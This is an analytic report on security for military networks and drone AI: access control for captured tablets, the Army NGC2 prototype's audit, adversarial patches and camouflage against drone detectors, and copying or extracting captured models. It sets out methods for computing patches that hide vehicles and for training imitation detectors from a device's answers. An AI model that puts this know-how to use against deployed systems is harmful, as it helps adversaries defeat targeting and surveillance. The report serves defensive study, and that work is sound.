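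Language models can create a way around these checks. If an assistant answers questions from a brigade's documents, developers may find it easiest to give it one account that can read everything. A captor with a squad's tablet could then ask the assistant for the brigade's plan, and the document server would handle it as a normal request. To prevent this, the assistant has to pass on the user's identity with each retrieval, so that the model never receives a passage the user could not open.

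### Files that carry their own rules

Checking requests does not protect a file that is already on the tablet. Data-level protection covers this case by encrypting each file separately and attaching a rule about who may open it. As in storage encryption, a random file key encrypts the contents and a second key locks the file key, but here only a key server can undo the lock:

```
protected file = Encrypt(file key, map layer)
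               + Encrypt(key server's key, file key)
               + rule: "2nd Brigade, Secret clearance, until 18:00 Friday"
```

To open the file, the lieutenant's tablet sends the locked file key and the rule to the key server. The server checks his identity and the device against the rule, unlocks the key, sends it back over an encrypted link and logs the event. A cryptographic seal ties the rule to the locked key, so a captor who changes "Friday" to "Sunday" in the rule cannot get the key unlocked.

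Unlocking the tablet's storage encryption usually opens every file at once, but here the captor also needs a key from the server for each file, even if he copies the files to another computer. Headquarters can withdraw access to a file weeks after sending it by setting the key server to deny requests for that file's key. The protection stays with the file across networks, but a file moving to a less classified network must still pass through a cross-domain solution.

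Withdrawing a captured tablet's access to the key server protects only the files whose keys aren't already on the tablet. If the user opened forty files that morning and the software kept their keys for convenience, the captor can read all forty. Deleting each key when the user closes the file reduces this exposure, but the tablet must then request the key again each time the user opens the file. The captor can also photograph whatever is on the screen. The key server becomes the most valuable target on the network, because whoever controls it can open every file that depends on it.

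### When the link is down

Jamming can separate a company from its brigade for hours, and both kinds of protection depend on a server that the company can no longer reach. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, estimates outages of minutes to hours for drone swarms, hours to days for maritime patrols, and days to weeks for ground sensors. The paper, by an independent researcher, has not been peer reviewed. According to the paper, stolen credentials stay valid for longer during such outages, and nobody detects their use in real time.

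Soldiers cannot open a protected file when the key server is out of range, even if the file is already on their tablets. A unit can download the keys for its mission before it leaves, but a captor who takes an unlocked tablet also gets those keys, and headquarters cannot withdraw them. A small key server in the battalion's command vehicle also keeps files available during an outage, but it puts the whole battalion's keys in one vehicle near the enemy. Loading the server with only the current operation's keys would limit the loss.

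Revocation, the cancelling of a device's credentials, has the same problem. Headquarters adds the lost tablet to a blocked list and sends the list out, but a cut-off company still has the old one. When another tablet contacts it, the company's equipment can check only two things without help: that a trusted authority signed the tablet's credential, and that the credential has not expired. A stolen credential passes both checks until it runs out. If headquarters issues credentials for 24 hours and the enemy seizes a tablet two hours after issue:

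```
24 hours − 2 hours = 22 hours of use left
```

For those 22 hours, any unit that has not heard of the loss will accept the tablet. The captor could read the positions the unit shares with its neighbours, or report an enemy column that does not exist.

A credential valid for one hour would end the enemy's access much sooner, but it would also expire on every friendly tablet. In the next table's scenario, the link is down for 24 hours, all the tablets renewed their credentials just before it failed, and the enemy seizes one of them as it fails.

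| Credential lifetime | Captor can use it for up to | Friendly tablets locked out for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 23 hours |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 20 hours |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 24 hours | 0 hours |

Each hour cut from a credential's lifetime gives a captor one hour less of access, but it also locks out disconnected friendly units an hour sooner. The right lifetime therefore depends on how long outages usually last. Units that face heavy jamming will need longer-lived credentials, even though their devices are the most likely to be captured.

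Short-lived credentials also give little protection if the captured tablet can renew them. A tablet that still has a link will receive a new credential every hour until someone reports the loss. If the report takes three hours, a one-hour credential can work in a unit cut off from the network for up to four hours after the seizure, and a 24-hour one for up to 27. Requiring the owner's card and PIN at each renewal would stop a captor who has only the tablet, but it would also interrupt the owner every hour, possibly during a fight.

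#### Reducing rights over time

Campbell proposes "authority decay", in which a device's access rights shrink in steps the longer it goes without contact with headquarters. For example, a tablet might lose access to the division's plans after two hours and to the brigade's after six, but keep exchanging positions within its own company for three days. Friendly soldiers who are out of contact would keep the information they need most, and a captor would quickly lose the most sensitive material. However, the captor would still have the company's positions, which enemy gunners could use to target the company.

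Because the scheme relies on a clock, a captor could keep a tablet's rights from shrinking by setting its clock back. Campbell's design includes defences against this. The device that receives a request should also use its own clock to check whether a credential has expired.

Campbell estimates that the checks in this design would take about 15 milliseconds, give or take 40%, on a small processor of a kind common in embedded devices. He took the time for the cryptography from published benchmarks and projected the rest from similar software, but did not measure the total on a drone. Even if the checks took several times longer, a user would hardly notice one on each request for a file. The delay would matter for a drone that checked every camera frame, because at 30 frames a second it has only 33 milliseconds for each one.

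On a slow radio link, sending the proofs may take longer than checking them. A common type of digital signature today takes 64 bytes. The smallest version of ML-DSA, a standard designed to resist quantum computers, takes 2,420. At 10 kilobits per second, a request with three signatures (one each for device, user and device health) would need:

```
3 ×    64 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10,000 bits per second ≈ 0.15 seconds
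3 × 2,420 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10,000 bits per second ≈ 5.8 seconds
```

Users would not tolerate a six-second wait for every map layer. Campbell's ground sensors therefore protect routine reports with short codes based on a shared secret, and use full signatures only for the few detections that may later serve as evidence. But a captor who extracts a shared secret can forge the routine reports.

### Spreading the news of a loss

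A company cut off from headquarters may still have contact with the company next to it. Headquarters can sign the blocked list so that any unit can pass it on, and a vehicle driving between two units can deliver it. Soldiers who saw the capture can also warn neighbouring units by voice radio, and those units could block the tablet by hand. Manual blocking needs a safeguard, because a captor with an officer's tablet could otherwise block friendly devices. Requiring two users to confirm each block would make that harder.

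Headquarters may also have to block a captured device in several systems. Ryan McArthur, of the Pentagon chief information officer's office, said in December 2026 that the department and the services run multiple systems for identities and access, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Seeks to Modernize IT Beyond Network Consolidation*. If a clerk blocks a lost tablet in only one of them, its account may stay open in another.

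Defense-Aerospace's *Extending ICAM into field units* (2025) reported an Army plan to extend identity management to field units and link account removal to authoritative records. That should close the accounts of soldiers who change jobs. After a battle, however, records may take days to show that a soldier is missing, and his account would stay open until then.

If a loss is reported late, the network can still limit what the captured device reaches in the meantime. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who runs the agency that operates the Pentagon's networks, described such a design in November 2026 (Harper, 2026, *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization*). A corps commander could accept more risk inside his own area, but data leaving it for the wider Secret network would pass through security equipment. Inside the area, micro-segmentation would divide the network into small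 zones with controls between them. A captured tablet would then expose one zone, or at worst one corps. Stanton warned that such networks are hard to configure, and that giving one to a command without training its operators would not work.

### The Army's command-and-control prototype

The Army has already built a battlefield network that lacked most of these controls, as part of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its programme to give commanders and soldiers one shared picture of the battle. Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype with partners including Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Microsoft. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the official responsible for authorising the prototype, called in a memo for treating it as "very high risk".

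BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) carries Reuters' account of the memo, in which Chiulli found that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or need, and that the system did not log what they did. Applications from other companies ran on the platform without an Army security assessment. One contained 25 high-severity flaws, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed. The memo warned that an adversary was likely to gain lasting access that the Army could not detect.

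These flaws would have made the loss of a single tablet very serious. Without role-based limits on access, a captor could have used a platoon's tablet to open a division commander's documents. Without a log, the Army could not have found out which documents the captor had read and would have had to assume he had read them all. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* notes that the lack of role-based limits contradicted the Pentagon's zero-trust principles.

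The companies and the Army responded that the memo was out of date. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot". Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform, which does not address the memo's complaints about the system as a whole. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the review had helped his staff find problems and "put mitigations in place". The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, goes further than his statement, since a mitigation can reduce a risk without removing it. According to Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, an automated summary of press reports, Garciga said that most problems took days or weeks to fix and that one application still needed work.

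According to dev.ua, the Army said its fixes let an exercise go ahead on 15 September without delay. Ten days is enough to switch on existing features or restrict who takes part in a test, but it is a short time to write access rules for every kind of user and application.

Public accounts from 2026 describe progress mainly on software security. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes an exercise at Fort Irwin, California, where the 4th Infantry Division used NGC2 with more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Each application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review. During recent tests, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it automatically. This is an improvement on 2025, and the monitoring could help against a captor who installs malicious software, but it would help less against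 one who uses the tablet as its owner did. Axios does not report whether the Army has fixed the access limits and the logging.

The exercise also showed why soldiers resist security checks. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, said an earlier version made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with further controls running in the background. This is a sensible trade, but if a tablet is captured after that login, its protection depends entirely on the background controls detecting the captor. Some soldiers also lost access to parts of the platform when their connections failed.

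The Army is already committing to the system. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it chose Anduril in June to lead the common data layer, under a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. *Army Modernization* (2026), by the congressional watchdog GAO, gives a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. It also summarises an Army evaluation of tests held in January and February 2026. The subjects left for later events include how the data layer and the cloud work together when links are poor or absent, how to simplify data translation across NGC2, and how resilient the system is, including a review of its vulnerabilities and its chances of surviving new threats. GAO examined schedules and costs and did not judge whether NGC2 is secure.

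### The Pentagon's schedule

The Pentagon's unclassified and Secret networks are supposed to reach "target level" zero trust, which consists of 91 requirements, by the end of fiscal year 2027 (30 September 2027). The department plans to reach the "advanced" level, which consists of the full set of 152 requirements, in fiscal year 2032, according to *Zero Trust Sprint Update* (Resnick, 2025), slides by the head of its zero-trust office.

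The 2027 zero-trust deadline largely covers command-post servers and soldiers' tablets, but not the weapons they direct. Federal News Network's *Zero trust for weapons systems will be a 'heavy lift' for DoD* (2024) reported that the mandate leaves out platforms such as tanks and aircraft, though officials wanted it to cover the networked systems that support them, including command and control. A drone's ground station could therefore fall under the deadline while the drone does not.

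For operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment, Resnick's slides give notional dates of fiscal year 2030 for target-level zero trust and 2033 for advanced level. They give no date for weapon systems. A year later, the target seems to cover more systems but may demand less. UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons*, which summarises a Defense News story of 3 December 2026, describes 2030 as the target for beginning to introduce zero trust in operational technology, weapons and critical infrastructure. That would be a much weaker commitment than reaching target level by then, but a translated summary is thin evidence of which one the Pentagon now means.

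Zero trust guidance has appeared faster for operational technology than for weapons. MeriTalk reported that in November 2025 the Pentagon published a list of 105 activities for operational technology, 84 of them for target level. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* describes a later information sheet, dated 8 October 2026, whose announcement set no deadline. In slides, Resnick promised guidance for weapon systems "soon", and MeriTalk still listed it among the department's plans in February 2026. No public version seems to have appeared by early December.

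Old equipment explains much of the delay. UA.News quotes a Coast Guard official who said that certifying a gun system takes 15 years and that some hardware changes require opening a ship's hull. Neither problem applies to a cheap drone that its maker designed last year and updates every few weeks. The Army's 2026 rules for small drones already encourage units to keep them off the department's network. For new drones that do connect, the Pentagon could use the purchase contract to require a separate identity for each aircraft, short-lived credentials and a log of every request, without waiting for guidance written for tanks and warships.

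## Using a captured model to fool models still in service

Headquarters can cancel a captured drone's credentials but not its weights, and every other drone with the same software version carries an identical copy. An enemy who extracts the weights can use them to work out how to disguise a truck so that those other drones miss it. Researchers regularly fool detectors this way on a computer, but it is much harder on a road, with a printed sheet and a drone overhead. An enemy who has captured nothing can also have some success by designing the disguise with a detector that anyone can download.

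### How weights guide the search

A detector gives each possible object in a picture a score and reports a vehicle if the score is high enough. With the weights, an attacker can calculate how much the score would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. Developers use the same calculation in training, when they adjust the weights to reduce the model's error. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to increase the error:

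```
choose a change d to maximise   Error(model(picture + d), correct answer)
subject to                      no pixel value changes by more than a set limit
```

The simplest version, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step, moving every pixel value by the full limit in whichever direction raises the error.

A much simplified detector shows why the direction matters. Its score is the sum of 196,608 pixel values (256 by 256 pixels in three colours), each multiplied by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker can change each value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a person would hardly notice.

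```
all changes in the right direction:  196,608 × 0.01 × 0.01  ≈ 19.7
changes in random directions:        √196,608 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04 (typical size)
```

An attacker who knows the weights can choose tiny changes to the input whose effects all add up, while the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the method to work.

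A white-box attack is built with full knowledge of the target model. An attacker without the target's weights can instead try a transfer attack, which is built on another model and then used against the target. Transfer attacks often work because models that learned the same task from similar pictures tend to rely on similar features.

### From pixels to a printed sheet

An enemy on the ground cannot edit the pictures inside a drone and can change only what its camera sees. One method is an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern computed to make a vision model miss or mislabel an object. The attacker may use any colours but only a limited area. Because the drone's height and angle vary, as does the light, the computer pastes the patch into many pictures at random sizes, rotations and brightness levels, and looks for the pattern that works best across all of them. Woo and Lee (2026),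 in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, used this formula:

```
choose a patch to minimise, over many pictures and conditions:
    the highest vehicle score in the picture
  + 0.01 × a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce
  + 2.5  × a penalty for sharp changes between neighbouring pixels
```

The researchers trained YOLOv3 to detect cars in overhead pictures, then attacked it with access to all its weights. YOLOv3 is an older relative of YOLOv5, the detector that Russia's V2U reportedly uses. The table gives YOLOv3's mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when it misses cars, reports cars that are not there or misplaces its boxes.

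| Where the patch was | No patch | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 56.2 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Strips on three sides of the car | 56.2 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
| Strips on two sides of the car | 56.2 | 39.7 | 10.9 |

Woo and Lee attribute most of the damage to the computed pattern, not to the presence of a patch. These figures support that claim only for the strips on two sides. On the roof, a random pattern alone caused 36 of the 50 points of loss. Their other measure, the average fall in the detector's score for each car, supports the claim better, with a fall of 73% for the computed roof patch and 29% for the random one. On either measure, an attacker could have caused a good part of the damage without knowing anything about the model.

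The outdoor tests used roof patches printed at about 1.2 by 0.8 metres and three cars, filmed from roughly 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. On the street, the roof patch cut the average score to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Over the car park, the results ranged from 21% to 75%. In the computer tests, strips around the car had lowered the score most, but outdoors they left it at 43% in one test and 75% in another. The table of outdoor results cites an earlier publication, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

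A patch that lowers a detector's score for an object hides the object only if the score falls below the detector's cut-off. If a car normally scores 0.9, a patch that leaves 25% of that score brings it to about 0.23, which is below many cut-offs. A patch that leaves 75% brings it to about 0.68, and many detectors would still report the car. A captor can usually find the cut-off in the drone's code or settings.

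### What captured weights add

Every army can already download detectors and practise attacking them, so a captured model is valuable only for what it adds to that. The clearest published comparison is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, from the US research organisation RAND. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a small network that sorted pictures into ten classes with 73% accuracy, then attacked it five times, changing what the attacker knew each time.

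| What the attacker had | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| The weights | 8% |
| The training pictures and the architecture | 10% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| The training pictures only | 16% |
| Neither | 18% |

An enemy who downloads the public detector that a drone's developers started from, and trains it on pictures of their own, is closest to RAND's attacker who had only the architecture. In this test, that attacker lowered accuracy by 58 points, and having the weights would have lowered it by another 7. The real enemy might do slightly better than RAND's attacker, who had to train from scratch, because the enemy's model and the drone's model both start from the same public weights.

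But Zhang and colleagues warned that results would vary from case to case, and theirs may understate the value of weights. They used the one-step method, while attacks that repeat the step many times usually gain more from full knowledge. In Min and colleagues' tests on a compressed ResNet-18, the gap was far larger between an attacker who could read most of the network and one who could read none of it and had only a small set of pictures for building a substitute.

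The advantage of having the weights therefore depends on how good a substitute the attacker could build without them. An army that wants to hide its trucks is well placed to build one, because it can take as many pictures of them as it likes from its own drones. Its cameras will differ from the enemy's, but this may not matter much. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, the target model's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

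More recent work on vehicles also finds that attacks transfer between detectors. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that whole-vehicle camouflage computed on two detectors, Faster R-CNN and ViTDet, also worked on detectors of other designs. The physical test used patterns projected onto 3D-printed model cars, so it shows little about how the camouflage would work on real vehicles in field conditions. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) describes a method that beat earlier ones when the attacker knew the detector, and in most tests when the attacker did not. Its success varied noticeably between types of detector.

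No public experiment appears to have compared a captured vehicle detector with the public model it came from, the comparison a military would most want. The nearest evidence is a simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, in which attacks built on an approximate copy of an image classifier fooled the original more often than attacks built on a separately trained model did.

Success rates also leave out what is probably the most practical benefit of a captured model, the chance to test disguises before using them. An enemy who designs a pattern using a public detector finds out whether it works only when the drones arrive. With the captured model, they can try a hundred patterns in an afternoon, along with ordinary nets, paint and decoys, and send out only the trucks whose disguises worked in testing. They can also find out how crude a decoy can be while the model still classifies it as a vehicle,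 which is useful to an army that wants its opponent to waste munitions.

### Why patches fail outdoors

The RAND team also tested printed patches on a Jeep, again giving the attacker full knowledge. In computer tests, the attacks cut detection to nearly zero for all three detectors. The researchers then had the Jeep driven around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. At low heights, the patches confused the detectors, which in some frames identified the Jeep as two separate objects. Above about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern.

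The limit comes from how many pixels the pattern covers. Suppose a camera 1,920 pixels wide sees a strip of ground 60 metres across:

```
1.2-metre patch, 60 m of ground in view:    about 38 pixels wide
same patch from five times the height:      about 8 pixels wide
```

Many detectors also shrink the picture before processing it, so very little of the pattern would be left. The patches in Woo and Lee's paper still had an effect at 40 and 60 metres, so RAND's 100 feet is not a fixed limit. The range varies with the camera, the patch size and the detector. In the 2025 camouflage tests, fog and rain obscured the pattern. Detectors performed worse at longer distances, but this did not reliably help the camouflage, because its texture faded too.

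Zhang and colleagues calculated that even if a patch worked in 99% of frames, a detector processing 30 frames a second would still spot a moving vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is enough to follow it. The calculation treats each frame as a separate chance to spot the vehicle, but neighbouring frames show it from almost the same angle. A patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next, so the gaps between sightings could be much longer.

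The RAND team judged from these tests that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, and that cheaper ordinary methods often work better. The team was considering surveillance aircraft many kilometres away, against which an attacker might need a patch the size of a football field. A small attack drone, by contrast, flies towards its target, so a patterned sheet on a vehicle's roof is plainly visible in the last seconds. But the patch may come into view too late. CSIS reports that the recognition range of AI-equipped drones in Ukraine has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat. A drone that locks on at that distance does so before its camera can resolve a patch, so the patch would have to make it lose a vehicle it was already following.

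A bright pattern can also attract a human operator's attention. *VFACamou* (2026), a paper on clothing that hides people from drones, criticizes existing adversarial patterns as easy for humans to see. It reports that a pattern matched to the surroundings still cut detection rates on several detectors, although this pattern is for soldiers' clothing, not trucks.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has funded two programmes on such attacks. One of them, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), looked for general defences. NDTV, citing a DARPA statement, reported that researchers from IBM, Google and other organisations in the programme released a platform for testing defences, a software toolbox and APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches work against object detectors in the real world. These gave outside researchers a common way to compare results, but they did not test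 any fielded weapon.

The newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to fill that gap with a team that attacks the military's own AI systems. DARPA stated that the attacks known from research "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", and that the real risk to battlefield systems is therefore largely unknown. Researchers usually test the attacks under much cleaner conditions than those on a battlefield. The lack of demonstrations is consistent with RAND's doubts about how well the attacks work in practice, but it could also mean that nobody has tested them in operational settings.

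SIGNAL Media described a four-month planning stage followed by nine months with four exercises, including repeated tests on unmanned ground vehicles. In May 2026, the software company Kitware announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that covers ground and air systems and includes field tests (Kitware, 2026). No results from the exercises appear to be public.

### Stripes, sheeting and nets in Ukraine

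Armies are already trying to confuse machine vision without access to the models' weights. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) reports that by early June 2026, photographs showed Russian supply trucks with black-and-white stripes and swirling geometric shapes, which experts thought might be meant to disrupt AI-assisted targeting. TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* compares the paint with the old tyres that Russian crews began laying on bombers in 2023. A senior US military technologist later confirmed that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that find targets by matching camera images.

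Todd Humphreys, who heads a navigation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin, said stripes might work because developers have few pictures of striped trucks to train on, so a model may not recognise one. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) also quotes him as saying that any one paint job would have a "brief shelf life", because developers could retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. UNITED24 Media cites a more sceptical assessment by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which points out that paint does nothing against a thermal camera. None of these reports gives a detection rate for striped trucks, and nobody has shown that the stripes were designed using a captured Ukrainian model. They look like guesswork, but Russia could use a captured model to test them.

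The propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia are the closest thing to a case in which captured software might have helped a defender. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian broadcaster's account of the New York Times investigation, names propane tanks among the targets that Ukrainian officials found in the drone's code. Tom's Hardware describes the plastic sheeting that defenders have propped at odd angles around such tanks, along with some 240 miles of netting, but neither account links the sheeting to the code.

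The timing does not settle the question. УНН's *Из-за атак рф дронами в Запорожье планируют запустить мобильные АЗС* reports that on 23 June, two weeks before the strike that killed three people, the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said petrol stations had received standard designs for protection and had begun to use them. He did not mention image recognition. Drones were already hitting petrol stations, so nobody needed the code to see that the tanks were in danger. However, Meduza notes that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the strike, so officials could have read the code by then.

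If the code did help, the list of target classes would have been enough. Such a list indicates that the drone recognizes objects by their appearance, so changing how they look may be worth trying, and it shows which objects to change. The weights would have let engineers test the sheeting before they put it up. No one has published evidence that the sheeting works.

*Anti-drone "traps" in action* shows a Molniya drone tangled in a net over a supply road in the Zaporizhzhia region, and reports that Ukraine had installed 534 kilometres of such protection in seven regions by the end of 2025. A computed patch can fail when the enemy updates the drone's model, but a net does not depend on what the drone recognises and will catch the updated drone too. This is a good reason to doubt that an army short of time and money would put patches first.

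### Retraining and replacing the model

The most common advice after a loss is to replace the model. Zhang and colleagues estimated that updating the software takes hours, though training people in new tactics takes weeks. They did not estimate how long it takes to notice that an attack is working. When a model misses a truck, it produces no alert, so the owner learns of the miss only by luck or if people regularly check samples of the footage.

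Replacing a captured model helps only if attacks computed on it fail against the new version. There seems to be no published test of a physical patch against a retrained version of the same vehicle detector, but RAND's comparison strongly suggests that routine retraining is a weak defence. An attacker who trained their own network on the target's pictures, with the target's architecture, did almost as much damage as one who had the weights. An attack computed on the captured version would therefore probably work almost as well on one the owner retrained on the same pictures, even though every weight has changed.

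Retraining on examples of the attack works much better. The RAND team added simulated metal reflectors, which appear as small bright spots, to vehicles in radar images. The detector's precision fell from 57 to 32, and retraining it on images with reflectors restored precision to 56. The experiment was done only on a computer. Reflectors also always look much the same, whereas an enemy with the retrained model's weights could compute a new pattern.

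The enemy would have to capture the new version first, but this may take only days because cheap drones crash in large numbers. Storage encryption would help even if it held for only a few weeks, because developers can retrain small models that quickly, and the enemy would then be printing patterns for a version no longer in service.

### Giving drones different models

If drones carry different models, the capture of one reveals less about the others. RAND tested a version where the owner divides the training pictures among several models, fields one and holds the rest in reserve until the enemy steals the fielded one. The results were poor. Against an attacker with no inside knowledge, a single model trained on all the pictures kept 18% accuracy, while each of three models trained on a third of the pictures kept only 10% to 12%. The single model would have kept 8% against a thief with its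 weights, so switching to a reserve model gains 2 to 4 percentage points after a theft, but the split loses 6 to 8 points if no theft happens.

Training each model on all the pictures, but with a different architecture, avoids that loss. In RAND's comparison, an attacker who had the pictures but guessed the wrong network size reduced the target model's accuracy to 16% instead of 8%, which is still very low. The difference could be larger for a physical patch, which also has to work at a distance and in poor light, but nobody seems to have measured it.

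Mixing models within a group of drones should help more than giving each unit its own. Suppose, for illustration, that a patch hides a truck from the captured model 90% of the time and from any other model 50% of the time, and that the other models fail independently:

```
three drones with the captured model:          all miss about 90% of the time
one with the captured model, two with others:  0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 23%
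```

If each unit had its own model, the drones over any one road would still share the same weakness. Mixing three models within a group of drones means maintaining and testing three models instead of one, and the benefit shrinks if adversarial patches transfer between models as well as RAND's attacks did. The enemy could also capture all three models and search for one pattern that fools them all.

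The RAND team tried scrambling each picture in a secret way before the network processed it, which made the attacks much less effective. The pixel-shuffling version reduced the model's accuracy by 20%. It would also fail after a capture, since the drone has to carry the scrambling program along with the weights.

### Combining sensors

Paint on a truck does not change the heat of its engine, so a drone with a thermal camera may still detect it. RAND recommends combining different kinds of sensor and running detectors at several image scales, because a patch that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them. Using several scales takes more computing time but no extra hardware.

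The benefit depends on the rule for combining the answers. Suppose a patch leaves the ordinary camera with a 10% chance of finding the truck, while the thermal camera still has an 80% chance:

```
report a truck if either sensor finds one:   1 − (0.9 × 0.2) = 82%
report a truck only if both sensors agree:   0.1 × 0.8 = 8%
```

Under the stricter rule, the enemy has to fool only one camera. The looser rule finds more hidden trucks but also lets through the false alarms of both cameras. On a reconnaissance drone with a person checking its reports, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. A drone that picks its own targets may hit a civilian vehicle, so its designers have good reason to require both cameras to agree, which makes hiding easier. The extra camera also adds cost and weight, a serious obstacle on a $300 drone but a minor one on a reconnaissance aircraft.

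### Assuming the enemy has the weights

Developers can also assume that the enemy already has the model, which is close to the truth for an attritable drone, and test each version before release by attacking it with its own weights. Woo and Lee treat this kind of attack as the upper bound on what a printable patch can achieve. If a detector performs acceptably under it, a captured copy will matter less. If not, the unit at least knows the heights and angles from which the drone's reports are unreliable.

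RAND still advises the Pentagon to protect training data and details of its models, because the attacker in RAND's study did worse with each piece of information missing. The two approaches are compatible as long as commanders don't rely on secrecy for decisions that need the model to be right. A missed truck is most dangerous when the drone reports nothing and staff take that as proof that the road is empty. A second pass from another direction, or a person checking a sample of the video, would guard against that mistake whether the enemy used patches computed to fool the model or plain tarpaulins.

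Testing with known weights is among the cheapest of these countermeasures because the developers already have the model, and a field trial needs a vehicle, a drone and some large printed sheets.

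## Copying a captured model and recovering its training data

Besides testing disguises against a captured drone's model, an enemy can run it in their own drones or search it for traces of the pictures and documents its developers trained it on. Copying the model takes little skill if the weights file is readable, but the copy may be less useful than it seems. Attempts to recover training data have produced much weaker results on object detectors than on language models, which sometimes repeat whole passages from their training text.

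### Running the captured file

A captured drone with unencrypted storage holds everything a laboratory needs to run the drone's detector on another Jetson board. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) classifies copying the model this way as direct theft, as opposed to extraction, in which an attacker sees only a model's outputs and uses them to train an imitation.

Even a perfect copy may be of little use as a weapon, because armies train detectors to find the other side's equipment. If China copied an American detector of Chinese armoured vehicles, the copy would detect China's own vehicles. A copy would be more useful if the model detected things both sides have, such as lorries, soldiers and small drones, or the Soviet-designed tanks that Russia and Ukraine both use.

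The copy also becomes outdated as its targets change. In 2024, Russian crews began welding large metal shelters over tanks to protect them from drones, and a detector trained only on earlier pictures might not recognise these tanks. The original developers can retrain their model when this happens, but the captor has to update the copy with their own pictures unless they recover a newer version from another crashed drone.

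### Retraining it on the captor's own pictures

A laboratory can adapt the captured detector to its own targets. It keeps the early layers, which respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, replaces the final layers, which assign the labels, and trains the result on its own labelled pictures. This should take fewer pictures than training from scratch. Attackers with partial copies of a model needed fewer pictures in simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, but they were rebuilding the same classifier for the same classes. The reduction could be smaller for a laboratory that wants to detect different vehicles.

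The laboratory could also start from a public detector. The captured detector's only advantage is what it gained from battlefield training, such as better detection of small vehicles seen from above, through smoke or under trees.

### Training an imitation on the device's answers

Even if encryption and tamper-resistant hardware protect the weights, the laboratory can show images to the running device and record its outputs. It can then train its own detector using those outputs as labels instead of labeling the images by hand.

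*MEAOD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested the approach on four detector designs. The simulated attacker knew the list of classes and had public, unlabelled pictures similar to the original's training pictures. In each round, the attacker ran the original on the pictures the imitation was least certain about and retrained the imitation on the answers. The attacker then searched the internet for pictures of the rarer classes, and stopped after 10,000 answers. The table gives the imitation's accuracy (mean average precision) as a share of the original's.

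| Original | Imitation | Everyday photos, random choice | Everyday photos, full method | Street scenes, random choice | Street scenes, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | YOLOv5 | 62% | 71% | 70% | 81% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv7 | 55% | 65% | 55% | 70% |
| YOLOv7 | YOLOv5 | 56% | 65% | 61% | 73% |
| Fast R-CNN | YOLOv5 | 72% | 81% | 67% | 85% |

Knowing the original model's architecture made little difference. A YOLOv5 imitation of YOLOv7 did at least as well as a YOLOv7 imitation, and Li and colleagues concluded that good query pictures matter more. The 85% in the last row is less impressive than it looks because Fast R-CNN was the least accurate of the originals. More answers improved the imitation only slowly, and with up to 25,000 answers it levelled off at about 86% of the original's accuracy.

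A device that processes 30 pictures a second would answer 10,000 queries in under six minutes. The full method takes much longer because the attacker has to train the imitation between rounds, which took about 28 hours on two graphics cards, compared with 80 hours to train the original YOLOv5. If the device erases its key soon after capture, the laboratory gets at most one pass with pictures it chose beforehand. In these tests, the imitation scored 9 to 18 percentage points lower when the pictures were chosen at random.

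Li and colleagues expected the attack to be harder where suitable pictures are secret, because detectors usually return nothing for scenes unlike those they were trained on. An enemy army can get suitable pictures more easily, because the drone's detector looks for that army's own vehicles, which the army can photograph as often as it likes. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also describes "data-free" extraction, in which the attacker generates artificial queries and refines them using the model's outputs.

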